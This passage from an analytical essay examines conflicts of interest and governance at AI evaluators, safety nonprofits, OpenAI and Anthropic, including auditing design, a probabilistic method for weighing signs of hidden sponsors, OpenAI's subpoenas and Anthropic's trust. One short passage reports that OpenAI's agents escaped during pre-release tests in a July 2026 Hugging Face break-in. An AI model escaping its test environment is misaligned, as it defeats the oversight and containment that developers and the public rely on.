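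Coefficient also has a conflict policy. According to the public summary, published when it was still Open Philanthropy, staff who investigate grants must list close friends, relatives, romantic partners and former employers who might create a conflict, and update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can require another reviewer or take staff off a grant. The policy also forbids staff to trade shares in certain companies. However, it covers the people who recommend grants and does not mention what the main donors own. Coefficient could address critics' concern with another rule, for example by letting a panel with no ties to Anthropic decide on grants to groups that evaluate the company.

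Nonprofits may come to depend on AI companies more directly. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved, and more as the company grows. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits. At a valuation of a trillion dollars, 5% would be $50 billion, about 700 times what METR raised in its record six months. The fund will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Because Anthropic owns the fund outright, an evaluator that took its money would be taking Anthropic's money, and METR's existing rule against company funding should exclude such donations.

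### Fellows in Congress and experts at the UN

Donors can also pay for the people who advise governments. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and other technologies and pays for them to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, and that some were working for committees with a role in AI law. Horizon says that its funders play no part in choosing or placing fellows.

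Congressional offices are short of staff who understand AI, so a free expert is valuable to them. Even if the fellow takes no instructions from the donor, the offices will hear more about the donor's concerns than about other risks if most applicants already share those concerns. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress, run by a scientific association. The same safeguards would suit both programs. An office could name the fellow's funder on its website and keep the fellow away from bills that would directly affect a company in which the funder has a stake.

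The United Nations faced a similar complaint about its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel had assessed both companies. Its first brief was on the Hugging Face break-in.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticize the panel for being opaque. They also think the brief treated the break-in mainly as a technical failure to align a model, when it should have addressed the company's liability. In their view, talk of losing control of AI lets companies off lightly. Bass believes that the same kind of talk, paid for by the same kind of donor, is a plot to bring companies under regulation. They can't both be right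 about whom such talk helps, and a list of donors can't settle the question. To find out, someone would have to compare the panel's drafts, see who proposed which changes, and check whether members with ties to a company helped write about that company.

### What independence would require of the new auditors

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement carries out part of the voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, so the companies will have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors should check against.

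Evaluators have long looked to older professions for a model. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, argues that the field should follow the example of larger, well-established industries. But those industries have had conflicts of interest too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

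Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in the study, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, which leaves an AI auditor more room to bias a verdict.

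The table applies these lessons, and those of the dispute over METR, to the six companies.

| Question | Arrangement that keeps the auditor dependent | More independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company it will audit | A public body, or a random draw from an approved list |
| Who pays? | The company, which can negotiate the next fee | A pool funded by all six companies, at a fixed rate |
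| Who can end the contract? | The company, at any time | The company, only for reasons it has to publish |
| What may the auditor own? | Anything it discloses | No shares in any of the six, with limits on gifts from large shareholders if it is a nonprofit |
| Who may work on the audit? | Anyone the auditor trusts | Nobody with a partner, close friend or recent job at the company |
| Who reads the report? | The company's managers | The board and a government agency in full, and the public with security details removed |

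Few organizations could meet all these conditions today. Specialist nonprofits know the subject but are small, and many of their staff have friends at the companies. Big accounting firms have the staff, but they also sell consulting to technology companies and have less experience testing AI models. A company could hire both, with an accounting firm responsible for the verdict and specialists running the tests. In January, outsiders can ask each of the six to publish its contract with the auditor, which should show who can fire whom and who can see the report.

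## Weighing the signals without accusing the innocent

Someone checking an organization may find several signals, such as a donor missing from its website, a phrase missing from its mission statement, and a researcher who left angry. Each could point to deceit but also has ordinary explanations, and a false accusation can drive away a small group's donors or staff. The checker has to work out which explanation fits best, and how sure to be before saying so in public.

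### Five explanations

1. *Honest change of mind.* The organization learned something and openly changed course, as MIRI did.
2. *Lack of capacity.* It meant to keep its promise but didn't have the money, people or time.
3. *A plan that does not work.* It does what it promised, but the work does little for the goal.
4. *Drift.* Its goal moved gradually, without an announced decision.
5. *Concealment.* Its leaders know about the gap, or about a sponsor, and hide it.

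More than one explanation can be true, and there may be no gap between the stated and actual goals. The table shows which explanations would lead a checker to expect each signal.

| Signal | Explanations that fit | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A funder is missing from the website | Lack of capacity, concealment | Whether the group names the funder when asked, and whether it lists small donors but omits the largest |
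| The mission statement changed | Honest change of mind, drift, concealment | Whether the group announced the edit and gave a reason, and whether the work changed before the words did |
| Staff are leaving | All five | Reasons that several people gave separately at the time, and departure rates at similar organizations |
| Its messages match a company's | Concealment, honest change of mind, or simple agreement | Shared mistakes or odd phrases, and what the group said before any grant |
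| It is silent about a sponsor's faults | Lack of capacity, drift, concealment | Whether it has criticized other companies for the same faults |

Departures are the least useful signal for telling which explanation is right, because people leave when they preferred the old plan, the money runs out, they stop believing in the work, the goal drifts, or they discover a secret. A plan that doesn't work may produce none of the other four signals, so someone who looks only for suspicious behavior will miss it.

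### From signals to a probability

A signal's likelihood ratio measures how much the signal should change a checker's mind. It is the chance of seeing the signal if the accusation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the accusation is false. If 60% of groups with a hidden sponsor leave a large donor off their websites, and 20% of other groups do the same, the ratio is 3. A signal with a ratio of 1 is useless, and one with a ratio below 1 counts in the group's favor.

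In a hypothetical case, a checker investigates an advocacy group, initially thinking that 10% of such groups have a hidden sponsor. The checker then finds a missing donor (ratio 3), messages that match a company's (ratio 2), and silence about that company's faults (ratio 1.5). The table starts with 1,000 such groups and keeps only those that show each signal in turn.

| Groups that remain | With a hidden sponsor | Without one | Share with a hidden sponsor |
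|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Missing donor (60% against 20%) | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| And matching messages (50% against 25%) | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| And silence (60% against 40%) | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The calculation is shorter with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3, 2 and 1.5 gives 9 to 9, or 50%. A checker who accused every group with all three signals would be wrong half the time.

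Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signals are independent, apart from any connection through a hidden sponsor, and often they aren't. A group that sincerely agrees with a company will repeat its arguments and find little to criticize, whoever funds the group. If this overlap reduces the second and third ratios to 1.3 and 1.1, the odds are 4.29 to 9, a probability of about 32%. The overlap is easy to miss because one underlying fact can appear in the folder several times under different headings.

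One good document can outweigh all three signals. Suppose the checker finds founding papers signed by the company's lawyers, and such papers are 50 times as common among groups with a hidden sponsor as among other groups. They would raise the 50% to 98%, and the more cautious 32% to 96%. The checker should look just as hard for evidence against a hidden sponsor. If 10% of groups with a hidden sponsor ever take a position that costs the sponsor money, and 40% of other groups take such a position against the same company, then finding one has a ratio of 0.25 and would lower the 50% to 20%.

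The starting estimate is the least reliable number, because nobody has counted how many AI groups have hidden sponsors. If the checker starts from 1% instead of 10%, the original three signals raise the probability to only 8%. When the verdict depends that much on the starting guess, the checker needs better evidence.

### How sure to be before accusing

How sure the checker needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Suppose publicly accusing an innocent group does nine times as much harm as failing to expose a guilty one. An accusation is then worth making only if the chance of guilt is above 90%, because at 90% the two expected harms are equal. The chance that the invented group is guilty is far below 90% until the founding papers are found.

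Asking a group who funds it does almost no harm, so even a 10% suspicion justifies the question. A donor with a 32% suspicion could reasonably delay a grant until the group answers. A reporter with the same suspicion can publish what is certain without guessing at the motive, for example that the group's website doesn't name its largest donor and that the group declined to explain why.

### Why shared staff, friends and opinions add little

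AI safety is a small field, and many of its people have worked together, lived together or taken money from the same few donors. Suppose 90% of groups with a hidden sponsor employ someone who used to work for that sponsor or one of its grantees, but so do 75% of other groups. Finding such an employee is then only 1.2 times as likely if the group has a hidden sponsor, which raises a 10% suspicion to about 12%. Finding five adds little, because people recruit their friends.

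The Foundation for Freedom Online relied on this kind of evidence in its September 2026 attack on AI safety groups. It pointed out that one AI safety researcher had been a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank the foundation associates with censorship, and that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders. METR does not test immigration policy, and an honest evaluator could have a leader with unusual views on immigration just as easily as a dishonest one could.

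A tie is informative when it is rare among innocent groups. If a group's treasurer is also the suspected sponsor's lawyer, it is worth calling to ask why. Common ties can still justify conflict-of-interest rules, because applying them doesn't require accusing anyone.

### Deliberate and accidental gaps

Crilly and colleagues, who studied "faking it" and "muddling through" at 17 multinationals, looked for combinations of conditions rather than single causes. They scored each company on four conditions:

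- how easily companies in its industry could hide what they did
- how far outsiders agreed about what the industry owed society
- whether the company's managers saw social responsibility as a business opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk
- how far those managers agreed with one another about what the company owed society

To score the first condition, the researchers compared outsiders' ratings of companies with a rating agency's better-informed scores. Outsiders consistently rated banks and food companies too generously, which suggested that those companies could hide a lot. The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that went with having policies on paper but taking little action. They found two combinations, and three companies fit each one.

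| | Deliberate gap | Accidental gap |
|---|---|---|
| Could the company hide its practices? | Fairly easily | Not easily |
| Did outsiders agree on what they wanted? | In some cases | No |
| Did managers agree with one another? | No | No |
| How did managers see the policy? | Mainly as a way to reduce risk | No consistent pattern |
| Who was in charge of it? | Communications or corporate relations | Largely regional offices and business units |

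Disagreement among managers appears in both columns, so a checker can't use it to tell which kind of gap this is. It is more useful to know who runs the policy. Faking is more likely if an AI developer's communications department is in charge of its safety commitments and the people who approve launches have no part in them. At a ten-person institute, though, the communications officer may be the only one with time to write a policy.

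Another clue is who knows about the failure. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought that even its headquarters lacked information about conditions there. If so, headquarters can't have been hiding them. A checker can ask a developer's head office and the team doing the work the same question, and see whether the team's answer surprises the head office.

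The study is a limited guide to motives. The two combinations covered 0.58 of the gaps on a scale from 0 to 1, so other causes are probably common. The researchers inferred intent mostly from interviews, including some with the companies' critics, and they warn that establishing causes would take data over time or experiments. One bank looked worse than its conditions predicted, but it had adopted its policy only in 2004 and its ratings later improved, so it may have needed more time.

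### What an organization leaves out

Organizations can also mislead by publishing a lot and omitting the worst. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel measured this at 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using environmental data from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they calculated the share of its relevant environmental indicators that it disclosed and the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators covered. The score is the first share minus the second. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more selective disclosure.

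In their example, a railroad causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, so the railroad looks more open than it is. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

Marquis and Toffel found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental performance scored about 0.1 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups, stronger civil liberties and closer ties to the rest of the world. The number of environmental groups and the strength of civil liberties had no clear effect on companies in general, only on heavy polluters. The researchers attribute the pattern to heavy polluters expecting people to check and fearing getting caught.

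The data fit that explanation but don't prove it. The damage figures were estimates from a model based largely on each company's industries and sales. A steelmaker that reports only its greenhouse gases also gets a good score, because those gases cause most of its damage, although the researchers did adjust for industry. A company that discloses nothing scores 0, the same as one that discloses everything. Leaving out the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the results, but anyone who uses the measure should count them separately.

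Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) suggest in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* that disclosure programs could tailor their requirements to the companies more likely to report symbolically. For AI, that might mean looking harder at developers and nonprofits that few journalists follow. The best-known organizations already get most of the attention and may be least able to choose what others see.

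The measure also helps to separate lack of capacity from concealment. Suppose an evaluator finishes ten reports and publishes eight, but the missing two contain 60% of what matters. It has published 80% of its reports and 40% of what matters, so its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. An evaluator that was short of staff would tend to leave out whatever took longest to write up, whether the news was good or bad, while one with something to hide would leave out the bad news.

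There is no agreed measure of how serious each AI risk is, so the checker should decide how much each report matters before finding out which are missing. An evaluator may also have a good reason to withhold its most alarming results, such as instructions for making a weapon, but it can still publish its conclusion without the details.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to investigate whether its rivals were secretly behind its critics. By October, NBC News had counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents), according to Futurism. One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees. It had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law, and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

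*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy served legal papers on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at dinnertime in August. OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. It also asked for any documents on Musk's involvement in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a similar demand. Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

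#### OpenAI's reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said there was reason to suspect Encode because the group had backed Musk in court and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. He called subpoenas a standard part of litigation and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. An OpenAI lawyer said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those funders held shares in its competitors.

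The question was fair, because companies do set up groups that hide their sponsor, as OpenAI did a few months later with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. But the evidence was thin. Encode had criticized the restructuring, so it had its own reason to agree with some of Musk's arguments, and plenty of honest groups don't name every donor. Encode had also campaigned for a law that covers developers of the most advanced models, presumably including Musk's own AI company, which counts against the theory.

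The weakest clue concerned CANI, another group that opposed the restructuring. Its chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs Tesla. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street. OpenAI could have settled the matter by asking them. Even without their explanation, the name was poor evidence, because someone hiding a sponsor would probably avoid the sponsor's best-known brand.

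#### What the search found and what it cost

Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded. The company has continued to attack Musk in public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Kwon asked two attorneys general to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior". A page on the company's website, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, alleges a smear campaign by Musk and "his intermediaries" but doesn't name any nonprofit that Musk secretly funded.

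OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish any proof on that page, so the lack of proof there is some evidence that the company found none. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Encode turned over nothing and courts can keep documents confidential.

The search harmed the groups regardless of what it found. Calvin called it the "most stressful period of my professional life". Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, and every insurer refused, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* quotes his view that becoming uninsurable is "another way of constraining speech". It also reports that a judge who had let OpenAI seek documents about Musk's plans to acquire the company was reconsidering in August, after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's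 head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal post that "this doesn't seem great".

Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked about Musk's money, the answer would have been "man I wish". An informal denial proves little, since a real front group would also deny the funding. But OpenAI could have asked each group to state under oath whether Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them had given it money, and offered to let a judge check the donor list in private. That would have answered the funding question without exposing the groups' conversations with reporters and lawmakers.

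### Model Republic and the critics of AI safety

A year later, Johnston in turn went looking for hidden sponsors. In September 2026, after a widely shared resignation, many accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were largely responsible for promoting these attacks. The article appeared in Model Republic, which shares its social media accounts with The Midas Project.

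Johnston started from long threads "exposing" safety advocates, tabloid articles that looked planted, and repeated claims that AI needs no regulation. On their own, these matching messages fit simple agreement as well as a paid campaign, because people who dislike AI regulation read one another's posts and react to the same news. Industry insiders who share such posts show that they like the message, but not that they paid for it. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

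Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* gave more detailed evidence in November. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" taken money, over more than a year, to endorse and link to articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns appeared to run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Most of the posts didn't disclose any payment, but one was labeled an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action.

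The labeled post is strong evidence that Build American AI paid for that message. It is weaker evidence about the other influencers, some of whom may have shared an article because they liked it. If Model Republic's method were right about nine people in ten, roughly eight of the 80 would be innocent. The method could be tested by applying it to posts about a subject with no suspected sponsor and counting how many it flags, though a contract or an invoice would be better evidence.

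The November findings also don't show that anyone paid for the September backlash. Some campaigns included attacks on "doomers", which makes paid posts in September more plausible, but confirming it would require matching particular posts from those weeks to particular payments. Model Republic has published its data, so others can try this. They should, because Johnston has campaigned against OpenAI and received one of its subpoenas, and Build American AI has ties to OpenAI's president.

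Even proof of payment would not show that the attacks were wrong, just as donors' Anthropic shares don't show that a safety group's findings are wrong.

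## Building an organization that keeps to its purpose

Even a careful check usually yields only a probability that an organization's stated and actual goals differ, and by then the organization has spent the money. Founders, boards and funders can act earlier by making rules that stop a future leader, investor or donor from redirecting the organization. Such rules work only if somebody uses them. Before relying on one, it makes sense to ask who can amend it, who can enforce it, whether the enforcers would learn of a problem, and whether they could withstand the consequences of acting. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the authority to amend and enforce its rules, but it was poorly placed to learn of problems or to withstand the consequences of using that authority.

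### Two goals and several audiences

*The Governance of Social Enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) is a conceptual article about organizations that pursue a social aim through commerce, such as microfinance lenders. Their boards have to monitor both social and financial performance, but only financial performance has standard measures. They also answer to investors and customers, who can take their money elsewhere, and to the people the mission is meant to help, who usually have no such leverage.

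The article distinguishes integrated hybrids, whose customers are also the people the mission serves, from differentiated hybrids, which sell to one group to pay for work that helps another, and so tend to drift toward the group that pays. Drift is harder to notice in an integrated hybrid because higher sales look like progress on the mission. For example, a lender that serves poor families can increase its sales by pushing small loans that leave them worse off.

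OpenAI has moved from the second design toward the first by counting ChatGPT's usefulness to the public as part of its mission. A board that accepts this view needs a safety metric that doesn't rise with sales.

### What the usual devices do

| Device | What it prevents | What it costs | How it has failed or can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Leaders taking up unrelated work | Freedom to adapt | OpenAI rewrote its own between 2015 and 2020 |
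| Nonprofit control of a company | Investors choosing the directors | Some investors stay away or ask for better terms | OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and had to take him back |
| Special share class | Other shareholders outvoting the mission's guardians | Nobody can remove guardians who go wrong | Its holders may drift themselves |
| Independent trustees | Managers judging their own conduct | Slower decisions by people who know less | The owner of Ben & Jerry's sold the business its independent board was fighting over |
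| Conflict rules | Private interests deciding votes | The loss of some well-informed people | Boards judge their own members' independence |
| Restricted grants | A grantee spending the money on something else | Paperwork and rigid plans | Robertson family's six-year lawsuit against Princeton |
| Varied funding | One donor gaining a veto | More time spent on fundraising | Donors who look separate may own shares in the same company |
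| Closing date | Survival replacing the purpose | Staff who leave before the end | The board votes to postpone it |

The directors of a US charity can usually amend its purpose clause themselves. The state attorney general can enforce the clause, but has few lawyers for many thousands of charities and rarely hears about slow changes. A clause is easier to enforce if it names something the organization will not do. Founders can make it harder to rewrite by giving an outside body a veto over amendments.

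A donor who restricts a grant has to enforce the restriction. In 1961, the Robertson family gave Princeton $35 million to prepare graduate students for government careers. The heirs sued in 2002, arguing that the university had spent much of the money on other things. In a 2008 settlement, Princeton agreed to pay about $40 million of their legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation, and kept the rest of the fund. The heirs could fight for six years because they were rich and had seats on the board that held the money. A smaller donor would do better to pay in yearly installments, since withholding the next one costs nothing.

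Funding from several sources helps protect an organization's purpose without anyone having to enforce a rule, but it is hard to achieve in a field with few donors. The FTX Future Fund, which had promised money to many AI safety groups, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. A cash reserve gives similar protection. If an organization's largest donor gives $500,000 a year, a reserve of $500,000 would replace that money for a year, giving the organization time to publish an unwelcome finding and look for other support.

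The Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, as its founder, Chuck Feeney, had planned. A closing date suits a foundation with a fixed fortune better than an institute working on a problem with no known end. The directors can usually postpone the date, unless the donor wrote it into the gift. A weaker version is to close the organization unless the directors vote every few years to continue.

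### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

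The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest deserves, and courts rarely second-guess a director who decides in good faith and has no personal interest in the outcome. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone harmed by a model can't sue on that basis unless they own enough stock. Stockholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so a modest investment fund could now bring such a case.

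The legal form therefore lets directors put safety first but gives them little reason to do so. Anthropic saw this problem early and wanted a structure to supply "the requisite accountability and incentives", as it explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

### Why dismissing Altman failed

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, and no investor could vote on the nonprofit's directors. Even Microsoft had no seat on the board.

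But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

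Some of the causes were avoidable. The directors had warned almost nobody, and two interim chief executives held the job in three days. The directors gave staff no example of what Altman had concealed, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors many of them had never met. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached those conclusions.

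The board's main problem, which better preparation would not have solved, was that it controlled the company but most of the company's value lay in people and computing power that could go elsewhere. If the directors had refused to give in, much of the staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. The employees would have lost little by leaving, so the board could have held firm only by wrecking the company it was supposed to oversee.

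Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the crisis also started OpenAI's effort to restructure.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally allowed that restructuring in October 2025. The table gives the main terms of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms.

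| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Only the foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Nearly the same people sit on both boards |
| Major changes | The foundation must approve changes to the company's mission, sales of major assets, and new shares that vote on directors | The foundation's board may give up these powers |
| Priority of the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count |
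| Safety committee | A committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Its members are part-time directors |
| Notice | The foundation gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission | The state still has to persuade a court to stop the change |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's own board decides who qualifies |

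The third term goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh a safety risk against profit. But if managers describe the choice of a launch date as a product decision, the ordinary balancing test may apply instead.

The safety committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that its questions had caused other delays, and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of how well OpenAI has kept the agreements. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive. The dates and lengths of the two delays would help show which.

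The same review found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. It had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit's committee authority over safety. Several people who wrote the review belong to groups in open conflict with OpenAI, including Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed. But they acknowledge where OpenAI has complied, and most of their evidence comes from testimony and company documents.

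Another limit is that the power to halt a release can't prevent harm during earlier testing. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during tests of models it had not yet released. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can act on a problem only if it knows about it. On June 27, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee.

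In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served only on the OpenAI foundation's board, and OpenAI had a month left to meet its deadline for naming a second. The two directors it had added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are important OpenAI customers. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but when the same people sit on both boards, they would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

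Either state can also agree to change its terms. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no parent charity. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard its purpose. The trust has up to five trustees, who hold one special share and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's share-sale documents describe the five classes of stock it now has.

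| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The trust | Four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

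The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and that one of their four board seats needs an additional approval. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the founders' share is voted. That share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

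#### A majority on paper

According to Kingston, a business ethics professor who commented on the trust in an online forum, Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board. One of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei able to break a tie as chief executive. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board, although nobody had changed a rule. A trust that wants to keep its majority should have a replacement ready.

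Anthropic's trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees need someone who can test a model and who doesn't report to the company's managers, though they don't have to be able to test one themselves.

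#### Who can change the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the trust explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. They presented this as a safeguard for an experiment. Critics saw a way for investors to remove the trust when it mattered most, and AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details. In October 2026, loops found no clause in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such clause must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

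Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, outside investors can no longer abolish the trust by themselves, which removes the critics' main worry. But the managers the trust is supposed to check can now help overrule it. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which reduces but doesn't remove their personal interest in the share price.

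The trust still has some protection. Delaware law requires the board to approve most charter amendments before stockholders vote, so four directors loyal to the trust could block a change to Anthropic's purpose that the founders wanted. The founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, could also block a change that the trust wanted.

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story about a draft filing, quotes a warning to investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Shareholders who later object to a costly safety decision will find it hard to claim that they weren't warned. The filing gives less information about how the trustees would act, stating only that the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body". Outsiders would learn more about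 its independence if the trustees replaced a director whom the founders wanted to keep.

### Whether staff and investors will always win

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that structures like these cannot be relied on to restrain the profit motive, because investors and staff can defeat them in a crisis. Investors who are kept from electing directors by special votes can still refuse to provide billions in further funding. Employees who own shares gain when the price rises, and they can easily find work at a rival. If a board makes an expensive decision for safety, both groups can threaten to leave, and a board that wants the company to survive has to give in.

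The events of November 2023 fit this argument closely, and Anthropic's business partners would have similar leverage. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no general vote. However, the company's suppliers also have contracts that govern when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from September 30, 2026. Zinner notes no sign that any supplier has used these contractual rights to pressure Anthropic. In a dispute over a delayed model, though, the finance department would be aware of them even if no supplier made a threat.

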